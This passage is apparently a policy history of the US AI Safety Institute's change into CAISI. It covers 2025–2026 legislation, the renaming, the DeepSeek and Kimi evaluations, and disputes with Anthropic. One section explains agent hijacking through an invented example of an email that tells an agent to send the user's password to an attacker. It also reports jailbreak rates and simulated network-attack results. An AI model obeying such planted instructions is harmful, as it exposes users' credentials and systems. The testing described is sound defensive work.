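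The main disagreement was about money. Congress had given the center up to $10 million for 2026. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, although appropriators would still have to provide it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially hired technical experts. Babin said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the center should perhaps get even more than the amendments proposed, but he did not want the figure to endanger the bill.

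The American Institute of Physics tracks the bill on its page *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which lists the committee vote as the last action. No vote in the full House was publicly known by early December 2026. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Any such bill would probably also have to pass through the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz has chaired since 2025 and which has already called for guardrails on the center.

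## What the Trump administration changed in 2025

Because Congress had not written the AI Safety Institute into law, the Trump administration could change it without a vote. During 2025 the administration cancelled the executive order that had given the institute many of its early tasks, kept its staff from attending an international summit, rewrote the terms for its outside partners and renamed it. It left the institute inside NIST, continued its voluntary testing and gave it new work on Chinese models. The official language changed more than the technical work, although some subjects disappeared from the institute's list of duties.

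### The end of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, his first day back in office. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter informing the Speaker of the House, shows that he did so through Executive Order 14148. Trump had promised since 2023 to cancel the AI order in particular, but he revoked it along with many Biden orders on other subjects. By his own count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Executive Order 14148 rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda.

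The revocation ended the reporting requirement, the compulsory part of Biden's AI program. It also canceled the order's instructions to NIST. But Fortune (2025) pointed out that it did not undo the creation of the institute.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He wrote that the United States had to develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The new policy, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, was to strengthen American dominance in AI for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for this. He also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, which put the institute's work in question, although the new order didn't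 name the institute.

### Kelly's departure and the Paris summit

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left on February 5. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), she wrote that she was confident the institute's "future is bright". She did not say she was forced out, and no public evidence suggests that she was. Whitford (2025), in *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, noted her strong ties to the Biden administration. People with such ties usually leave when the other party takes the White House.

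According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), which relied on three anonymous sources, the administration cancelled institute representatives' planned trips to the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 10 and 11. The sources said the White House also scrapped plans for other officials from Commerce and Homeland Security to attend, so the institute was not the only office affected. The delegation included Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan from the White House science office.

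The absence of the institute's staff from the Paris summit still affected its work with foreign institutes. In November 2024 it had hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, and the members had intended to make progress before Paris. The American delegation to Paris could speak about government policy, but it included none of the technical staff who had been working with the other institutes.

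Vice President JD Vance led the delegation. He opened his speech by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead. Later he added, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." An Associated Press story in The Journal reported that he also criticized the Biden administration as too averse to risk and referred mockingly to Kamala Harris's speech at the 2023 summit. For an audience in Washington, the speech linked "safety" to the Democrats Trump had just defeated.

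Vance's program was less hostile to the institute's work than those lines suggest. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keeping American AI ahead, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and making AI good for workers. Under the first, he promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse", which is a kind of security work. Hodges's *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025), a favorable column in the conservative Daily Signal, quotes his caveat that his program did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

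Vance's main target was Europe. Adamson and Madhani (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks, and Vance complained in particular about the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting regulation that limits speech and demands precaution before anyone has shown harm. A person can consistently hold that position and still want the government to test whether AI models could help someone make bioweapons. But Vance did not mention such testing among his priorities, and he used the word "safety" for what he opposed.

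The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration, although China did (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Days later, Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune reported that the British government explicitly dropped bias and AI-driven disinformation from its work. A Labour government made that change, so the move from "safety" to "security" was not confined to American Republicans.

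### The threatened and actual job cuts

On February 19, a week after the summit, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to fire 497 people and that this would gut the AI institute. The list included 74 postdoctoral researchers, as well as 57% of the incentives staff and 67% of the research and development staff working under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip manufacturing. NIST had about 3,400 employees, so it would have lost roughly one in seven.

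The planned cuts targeted probationary employees, who are generally new to their jobs and easier to fire. The institute was only about a year old and had hired most of its staff recently, so the cuts would have hit it hard even if nobody had singled it out. The CHIPS offices were also new.

Reports of the institute's closure were premature. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) said that some employees had received verbal notices but that officials had not decided how many to fire. On March 3, NIST fired 73 probationary employees, about 2% of its workforce. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices, and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025).

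| | Reported plan, February 19 | Firings on March 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Probationary staff** | 497 | 73 |
| **Share of NIST's workforce** | About 15% | About 2% |
| **Scientific and technical staff** | Included 74 postdocs | None |
| **CHIPS offices** | More than half of the staff in two groups | 42 people |

It isn't publicly clear why the number fell so far. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, may have played a part, since he had praised NIST at his confirmation hearing in January as having "some of the greatest scientists in the world", but no public record shows that he intervened. The count of 73 firings excludes people who resigned while waiting to learn whether they would keep their jobs. The threat of being fired can be enough to make researchers leave a young office that depends on them, because AI companies would happily hire them.

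### The new agreement with research partners

In early March, NIST sent a revised cooperative research and development agreement to the members of the institute's research consortium. This contract sets out what a federal laboratory and an outside partner will each contribute. Every member has to sign one, so NIST could change what it wanted from all of them by revising a single document.

According to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, the new version removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the partners' objectives. The reported differences come to this:

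| | Earlier agreement | Agreement of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Terms for the field** | "AI safety", "responsible AI", "AI fairness" | None of the three |
| **Bias to work on** | Discrimination by gender, race, age or economic inequality | "Ideological bias" |
| **Stated purpose** | Trustworthy AI | Human flourishing and economic competitiveness |

The new purpose came almost word for word from Trump's order of January 23, which also supplied the term "ideological bias." This is the clearest case in 2025 of the political vocabulary reaching the institute's technical partners. In April, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, at an agency that had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

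Researchers can study ideological bias, for example by using matching prompts from the left and the right. The administration could also argue that the earlier agreement had its own political slant, because it asked partners to look for the kinds of unfairness that progressives worry about most. A neutral agreement would have asked for methods of finding any unjustified bias, but NIST replaced one party's preferred example with the other's.

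Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a critic of people who warn that AI could cause human extinction, called the administration's approach a "witch hunt in academia", Biometric Update reported. Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, compared it to a Trojan horse that promised American leadership in AI while hiding "the dismantling of federal responsibility". Corso's complaint was mostly about money and staff, and the cuts at NIST turned out much smaller than he had reason to expect.

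The practical effect on the institute's testing was probably small. In 2024 the consortium had worked on ways to evaluate whether models could help with chemical and biological misuse, and on ways to strengthen safeguards, according to NIST. None of that work depended on the word "fairness". *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) suggests that work on discrimination had not gone far even under Biden. Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research group Data & Society, attended the November 2023 workshop at which NIST began setting up the institute. NIST had proposed a working group on "Society and Technology", and she asked it to consider discrimination in the other groups as well. NIST did not, and it later turned the society group into one on "Safety & Security".

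Oduro wanted the government to do much more about bias, so she had good reason to notice when that work was missing. Her account fits the tests the institute published. It also implies that the March agreement removed a promise that Republicans disliked and that the institute had mostly not kept.

NIST kept some of the old vocabulary. In June the consortium still described its purpose as "laying the foundation for AI safety across the world". The law firm King & Spalding later described a workshop that NIST had held through the "AI Safety Institute Consortium" on how AI agents use tools. The group became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium only in May 2026, and one of its six new task groups covers the "bias and limitations of generative tools", FedScoop reported.

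### Lutnick's statement of June 3

On June 3 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce called it "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the headline of its announcement. Lutnick explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

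The usual accusation, made by Ted Cruz and the House Judiciary Committee's staff, was that officials used "safety" as a cover for censorship. Lutnick said the cover was national security, and the same announcement gave the center mostly national security work.

"Regulations" could refer to Biden's reporting requirement, which relied on a national defense law, but that requirement had ended in January and the institute had never been responsible for enforcing it. The meaning of "censorship" is less clear because Lutnick gave no example. The institute's voluntary guidance had not limited innovators either.

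Lutnick then promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvao, writing for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, called the language "somewhat contradictory" (Carvao 2025). Lutnick had freed innovators from standards in one sentence and held them to standards in the next. A charitable reader could reconcile the two by taking him to mean that the government would test for attacks and weapons and leave everything else alone, which is roughly what the institute had already been doing.

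The statement is still important evidence because in it the cabinet secretary in charge of the institute officially gave censorship as the reason for changing its name. A senator's letter, by comparison, shows only what one politician thought of the institute.

### The center's new duties

Commerce listed six duties for the center, which amount to the following:

1. Write guidelines on the security of AI systems with the rest of NIST, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
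2. Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security. The center would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
3. Assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people use foreign AI, and how the international competition stands.
4. Look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave.
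5. Work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on tests and methods.
6. Represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the renamed institute's primary role as "more or less the same", since it would keep writing guidance, testing models under voluntary agreements and coordinating with other agencies.

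| | The institute under Biden | The center from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests of American models** | Voluntary, mainly on biology, cyberattacks, software skills and safeguards | Voluntary, mainly on cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons |
| **Guidance** | Voluntary, on misuse and safety | Voluntary, on security |
| **AI-generated content** | Research on watermarks, labels and detection | Not listed |
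| **Foreign models** | Not among its main announced jobs | Two of the six duties |
| **Work abroad** | Shared research with other safety institutes | Opposing foreign regulation, promoting American standards |
| **Outside partners** | Industry, universities and civil society | "Industry's primary point of contact" |
| **Place in government** | NIST | NIST |

The omission of work on AI-generated content was a loss for anyone who wanted the government to help people recognize fakes. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that in March 2024 Kelly had described watermarking as a focus of the institute.

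With the word "demonstrable," Commerce answered the complaint that people like Paul Christiano were studying speculative dangers, and favored abilities that a tester can observe today. Commerce did not mention the danger that an AI system might escape human control, which Biden's order had listed as an example of serious risk. But the words "such as" left the center free to study that danger, and Christiano kept his job.

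Observers disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and a sign of bipartisan support. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied for the institute and had an interest in treating its survival as a success. In July Carvao argued that the change marked a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation and speed. Oduro thought that industry had gained at the expense of academics and civil society, and that the government's interest in international collaboration on safety was "over".

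MacKenzie was closer to the truth about testing, where the continuity is easy to document, but Carvao and Oduro had a good point about whom the center would listen to. The institute had always claimed to help companies, as when Kelly said that "Safety is essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation". But it had also promised to bring in outside groups, and Commerce's announcement did not mention those groups.

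Oduro's prediction about collaboration was too pessimistic. The network of safety institutes kept working under a new name that also drops the word "safety", the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its members have since published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI, according to NIST.

### What the Action Plan asked of the center

Trump released the AI Action Plan on July 23, seven weeks after the renaming. The plan gave the center more work, some of it close to what supporters of AI safety had wanted.

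The plan put the center in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and other agencies. It urged the government to recruit leading AI researchers to the center and elsewhere. It also proposed a Defense Department research program, with the center as a partner, on how AI systems reach their answers, how to keep them under control and how to make them resistant to attack. People who worry about losing control of AI had been asking for that research for years, but the plan described it in terms of reliability and defense.

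The tasks concerning other countries largely repeated the June list. The center had to assess the abilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of the competition, and possible vulnerabilities and foreign influence. The plan also directed it to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, including of how closely the models followed the Chinese Communist Party's line.

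The plan put this last task in its section on protecting free speech, beside the instruction to revise NIST's risk framework. Michigan Public reported the planned revision together with Trump's "woke AI" order. The administration, then, saw the three measures as related. The revision would remove progressive ideas from federal guidance, the order would keep them out of federal purchases, and the last task would expose Communist ideas in Chinese products.

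### How the center tested DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose R1 model caused alarm in Washington in January 2025 because it came close to the best American models and anyone could download it. The center published its evaluation on September 30. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The center used 19 benchmarks, including some public ones and others it had built with universities and federal agencies.

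The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost all of the thirteen benchmarks that measured performance. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

The security tests came closest to the institute's old work. One measured "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. An invented example shows how such a test works:

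1. A user asks the agent to go through a mailbox and summarize the unpaid invoices.
2. One of the emails contains text from an attacker, telling the agent to send the user's password to an outside address.
3. The testers check whether the agent finishes the summary or obeys the attacker.

The institute tested DeepSeek's models for risks that it would have classed as "safety" a year earlier. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

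For the political test, the center asked the models questions and counted how often the answers matched narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. It found that the DeepSeek models' answers contained four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the American models' answers. In its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST explained that each question comes with a set of Party talking points. A model's score is the percentage of those points that each answer agrees with, averaged across all questions.

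### Weaknesses in the comparison

The security findings are the most useful part of the report because the differences are large and matter to a company choosing a model. But a company that downloads a DeepSeek model can add its own filters, so testing the model is not enough to determine how safe a finished product would be.

The claim about cost was weaker. NIST announced that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but the evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. NIST had four American models to choose from, and finding one that was cheaper is easier than showing that comparable American models are cheaper in general. The center also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold, since January 2025. However, the count began in the month R1 came out, and people can download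 a model without using it.

The political score depends heavily on choices that the headline ratio doesn't show. "Four times as many" could mean 4% against 1% or 60% against 15%, which would call for very different levels of concern. In the later evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so an American who used it only in English would meet much less propaganda than the Chinese score implies. NIST warned that the scores from the two evaluations are not directly comparable because it had expanded the set of questions for the later one.

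In the release, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but the center itself found that the models' shortcomings "may pose" a risk. Even if the measurements were sound, readers who already suspected that the administration wanted a report against a Chinese competitor would find support in the secretary's words.

The center has since published results less favorable to American models, which is one reason to trust its measurements. In 2026 NIST reported that DeepSeek's newer V4 model was about eight months behind the leading American models but cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

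### May the government judge what models say?

Many of the institute's critics had argued that federal officials should not decide which chatbot answers are acceptable. But to count "inaccurate and misleading" narratives, the center had to decide which claims about China fit that description. Some of those decisions are easy, such as marking a model wrong if it denies that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. A statement about Taiwan's status is harder to grade because it mixes history, law and current policy, and the American government has its own position to defend.

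The administration had a reasonable answer. China requires its developers to make chatbots reflect "core socialist values", so the test exposes censorship imposed by a foreign government. The center published its findings and had no power to make DeepSeek change an answer or to stop Americans from using the model. Someone deciding whether to build a product on DeepSeek is better off knowing about the slant.

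But anyone who gives this answer has given up the broad principle that the government should not judge what models say. If officials may grade political answers when they publish the grades and leave the decision to others, the only remaining objection is to pressure. Biden's institute meets that narrower standard at least as easily, since its published evaluations did not grade political answers. The State Department's Global Engagement Center had also existed to expose foreign propaganda, and the administration had shut its successor five months before the DeepSeek report. Republicans could fairly reply that the Global Engagement Center had paid a group that rated American news outlets, which the AI center had not done. But that distinction is about whose speech the government judges, and Republicans who draw it accept that the government may judge some speech.

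The finding that DeepSeek's models echoed "four times as many" false narratives as American models implies that the American models echoed some too. The center has voluntary agreements with American developers and meets their staff to discuss test results. If it told one of them that its model's answers were too favorable to Beijing, a federal official would be asking an American company to change an answer on a political question, which is what Cruz and the House staff had warned about in 2024. No public evidence suggests that this has happened. If Congress barred the center from advising companies on political content, it would have to say whether the ban covered Chinese propaganda.

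## Ties to Anthropic and control of the center in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration's distrust of AI safety came to focus on Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 to build the Claude models, and it has warned about AI's dangers and called for regulation more than its main competitors have. Its quarrel with the administration began to affect the center in April, when the White House reportedly pushed out the new director, Collin Burns, because he had worked at Anthropic. Over the next seven months the center stopped publishing some of its evaluations, lost another director and got a new name, and its officials began reporting informally to the White House. Security concerns and rivalry between offices explain most of those later changes better than ideology does.

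### Sacks's charges against Anthropic

The quarrel became public in October 2025, when David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, responded to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explained why AI made him both hopeful and afraid. Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state AI laws that he said was hurting startups. In a later post he accused the company of trying to bring in "woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states such as California. Sacks was making much the same charges against one company that Ted Cruz had made against Biden's AI program.

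Anthropic had lobbied for regulation. It supported SB 53, a 2025 California law that makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it opposed a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. AI regulation can favor big companies, as Greg Lukianoff had argued, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in his reply that SB 53's main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He also wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company agreed with much of Trump's AI Action Plan.

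The "woke AI" charge was weaker, because SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks and does not regulate a model's political slant. Sacks denied that the administration was targeting Anthropic and called the dispute a policy disagreement. That was a fair description at the time, since the company still had a Pentagon contract.

Anthropic's staff also bothered Republicans. The company had hired several former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director. Axios reported that by September 2026 the White House and its allies thought the company employed "too many Biden-era liberals, Democrats and strange Californians".

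### The Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026, talks broke down over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models in classified work, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use them for "any lawful purpose", as quoted in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Lawsuits followed, and the government made new deals with other AI companies.

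The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that Congress and the courts, rather than a supplier, should set the limits on what the military does. Anthropic argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible and its models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a person involved. Each side could have held its position and ended the contract. The label went further by treating an American company that had refused some terms as a threat to national security.

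The government's own behavior made the label harder to justify. In April Anthropic limited its new model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organizations because it was so good at hacking. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, noted an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model.

### Collin Burns's four days

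That month the Commerce Department chose Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to direct the center, but by April 23 he no longer held the post. Ian Duncan of The Washington Post reported that the White House had removed him (excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days*, 2026), but The Daily Signal gave a different account.

| | The Washington Post | The Daily Signal |
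|---|---|---|
| **Had Burns started work?** | Yes, on Monday, April 20 | He was still going through onboarding |
| **Who changed the plan?** | The White House, on Thursday | The Commerce Department |
| **Why?** | Officials worried about his time at Anthropic | The department wanted to go in a different direction |
| **Who said so?** | Unnamed people describing private conversations | Unnamed sources and a Commerce official |

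These accounts conflict less than they seem to. New employees often spend their first week onboarding, so Burns could have started on Monday and still been onboarding on Thursday. The White House could also have made the decision and left Commerce to carry it out. In its statement, Commerce praised the new choice, Chris Fall, without explaining why Burns was replaced. According to a note at the end of Mitchell's article, an earlier version said Burns was leaving the center, so the Daily Signal may at first have understood that he was already there.

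Later coverage mostly supports the Post. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the Associated Press report from November, reports that the director was "hired and then fired within days". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the White House's antipathy toward Anthropic, and Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the same reason. But these outlets may have taken the motive from the Post, so they should not count as separate confirmation. When Fall left in July, Mitchell repeated the onboarding account.

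There are more ordinary reasons to prefer someone else. Burns had just left a company whose models the center tests, and a director who has to stay out of every decision about Anthropic is less useful. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, whereas Burns was mainly a researcher. But Commerce knew all this when it chose Burns. A reversal within days suggests that someone who had not taken part in the choice objected to it, which fits the Post's account.

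Burns's removal is the best evidence that the quarrel with Anthropic affected the center. It is less clear that officials objected to AI safety itself. They might have blocked a recruit from any company that was fighting the Pentagon. Paul Christiano also kept his job, even though he had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until 2024. Still, the two motives are hard to separate, because the Pentagon fight was about limits that Anthropic considered necessary for safety.

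Three days before Burns started, the Washington Examiner published its investigation linking Biden's AI staff to a nonprofit whose main donor was an investor in Anthropic. There is no public evidence that the article influenced the decision, but it suggests how conservatives in Washington were describing Anthropic that week.

### More testing under Fall

Fall started the job while Mythos was changing minds in the administration. On May 4, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan to make the Pentagon test the safety of AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. The Office of the National Cyber Director had held two meetings with companies and trade groups the week before to discuss the dangers.

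The next day the center announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this "a sharp change" from the White House's earlier pursuit of rapid innovation without guardrails. NIST said the agreements allowed testing in classified settings and that evaluators from other agencies could take part. Transformer reported that later in May, Commerce removed a section about the agreements from its website without explanation.

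Within two weeks, the administration had rejected a director, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic, and given the center more models to test. Officials seem to have distrusted Anthropic and its former employees but become worried about what the models could do. The additional testing would be hard to explain if they still thought of testing as a Democratic project.

### The halt to published evaluations

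On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Companies could voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days. The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA would design classified tests of how well models could carry out cyberattacks. They would also decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

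The center already did much of this work. A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the order. Concern was growing at the time that models such as Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

This security concern is plausible. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could show criminals what to use it for, or show a foreign government which model is worth stealing. The NSA also has far more experience than NIST with secrets of this kind.

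Officials also fought over who would be in charge. The Journal described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross was one of the officials who told the center to stop publishing. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent and Cairncross then clashed with each other.

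Ideology does not explain the halt well. One of the three agencies that got the new work was CISA, which the White House had accused a year earlier of caring more about censorship than about protecting critical systems. If that accusation had still decided who could test AI, CISA would have been the first agency to be excluded. It was also a strange choice on practical grounds, because it had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed leader, as the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, noted.

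Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, also defended the center. In a June 26 letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he asked Cairncross and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the center keep working with the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and praised the center for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

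### What the center still published

The Associated Press report in November was too broad in describing the center as having stopped publishing its research. On July 17 the center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model that the center considered probably the most capable openly downloadable one at its release. Six days later the center and its British counterpart published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. The center's publication list on NIST's website also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing.

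The Kimi K3 report shows how detailed the published work still was. In one test, the evaluators asked the model to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack required 32 steps, such as finding a weakness in one machine and using it to reach the next, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulation had no defenders, so a success does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

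That report complicates the security explanation because it discussed American models' hacking ability, though only as a comparison, and warned that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. This information could be as useful to a criminal as to a company choosing which model to buy. The administration could reply that anyone can download and test an open Chinese model, while an American developer can privately fix an unreleased model.

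But the pattern also suited the administration's goal of American dominance. Since the halt, every model-specific evaluation on the center's list has covered a Chinese model. Readers learn a lot about the weaknesses of Chinese products and little about the risks of the American ones that most Americans use. This bias favors American companies more than it favors Republicans, and no public evidence shows that anyone intended it.

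### The June export controls

On June 11 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Bessent to warn that users could "jailbreak" Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so the warning is hard to dismiss as a political attack. The next day Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off the models for everyone within hours.

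Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30, according to a letter to the administration from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The senators criticized the process as opaque and unpredictable but accepted that the administration might have been responding to real security concerns.

The two sides described the events leading up to the order quite differently in Axios' *They screwed us*:

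| | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Releasing Fable** | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak was possible and released it anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |
| **Amazon's warning** | The company at first refused to do anything | It did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| **Foreign access to Mythos** | An organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party got access, and only then did officials threaten controls | Anthropic worked with the government on access and withdrew it in this case without needing a threat |

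Outsiders cannot settle most of this without seeing the messages. On the technical question, Anthropic argued that other models could do what Amazon's researchers had found Fable doing. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told PBS in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's findings agreed with Anthropic and thought the government had overreacted.

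Politics affected how Anthropic and the administration dealt with each other. One source told Axios that Anthropic had not appreciated "the ideological differences". The company had enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". Praise for the expert from Chris Krebs, CISA's former director, did not help, because Trump had ordered an investigation of Krebs the year before.

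But OpenAI also limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on June 26 after talks with the administration. Sacks and his allies had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI, which suggests that the concern about powerful models was real. Amazon's warning most likely prompted the controls, and months of bad relations probably made them harsher. Axios reached a similar conclusion from its reporting, blaming fast-moving technology and "personality differences" for the use of "a blunt instrument".

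The center had little influence on this. According to Transformer, officials briefed Fall on the models, and his staff seem to have tested one just before it went offline, but the decision resulted from a contest among people with access to Trump. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to help Anthropic restore access. Transformer is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, the EA-linked foundation, and favors a stronger center, but its account fits other reporting on the summer.

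According to Mitchell, Anthropic claimed that the center's researchers had tested the company's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because of the halt, readers could not check that claim against a public report from the center.

### Fall's departure and the move toward the White House

Fall resigned on July 20, about three months after taking over. Collins (2026) noted in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that no one gave a reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been meant to be temporary, but Commerce's April statement had called Fall "the next Director" without mentioning this. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on June 30, took over as the center's acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so in November.

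No public evidence links Fall's exit to ideology. He had served in Trump's first administration and had no known ties to Anthropic. He may have been filling in, or he may have disliked running an office that other officials kept overruling.

By then the White House was already becoming more involved in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report in The Information, described an October plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the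 time of Burns's removal.

This looks more like an effort to coordinate several competing offices than an attack on the center. Trump had just made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate the government's AI work. If the report is right, Lutnick's invitation also means Commerce did not simply lose control to a hostile White House.

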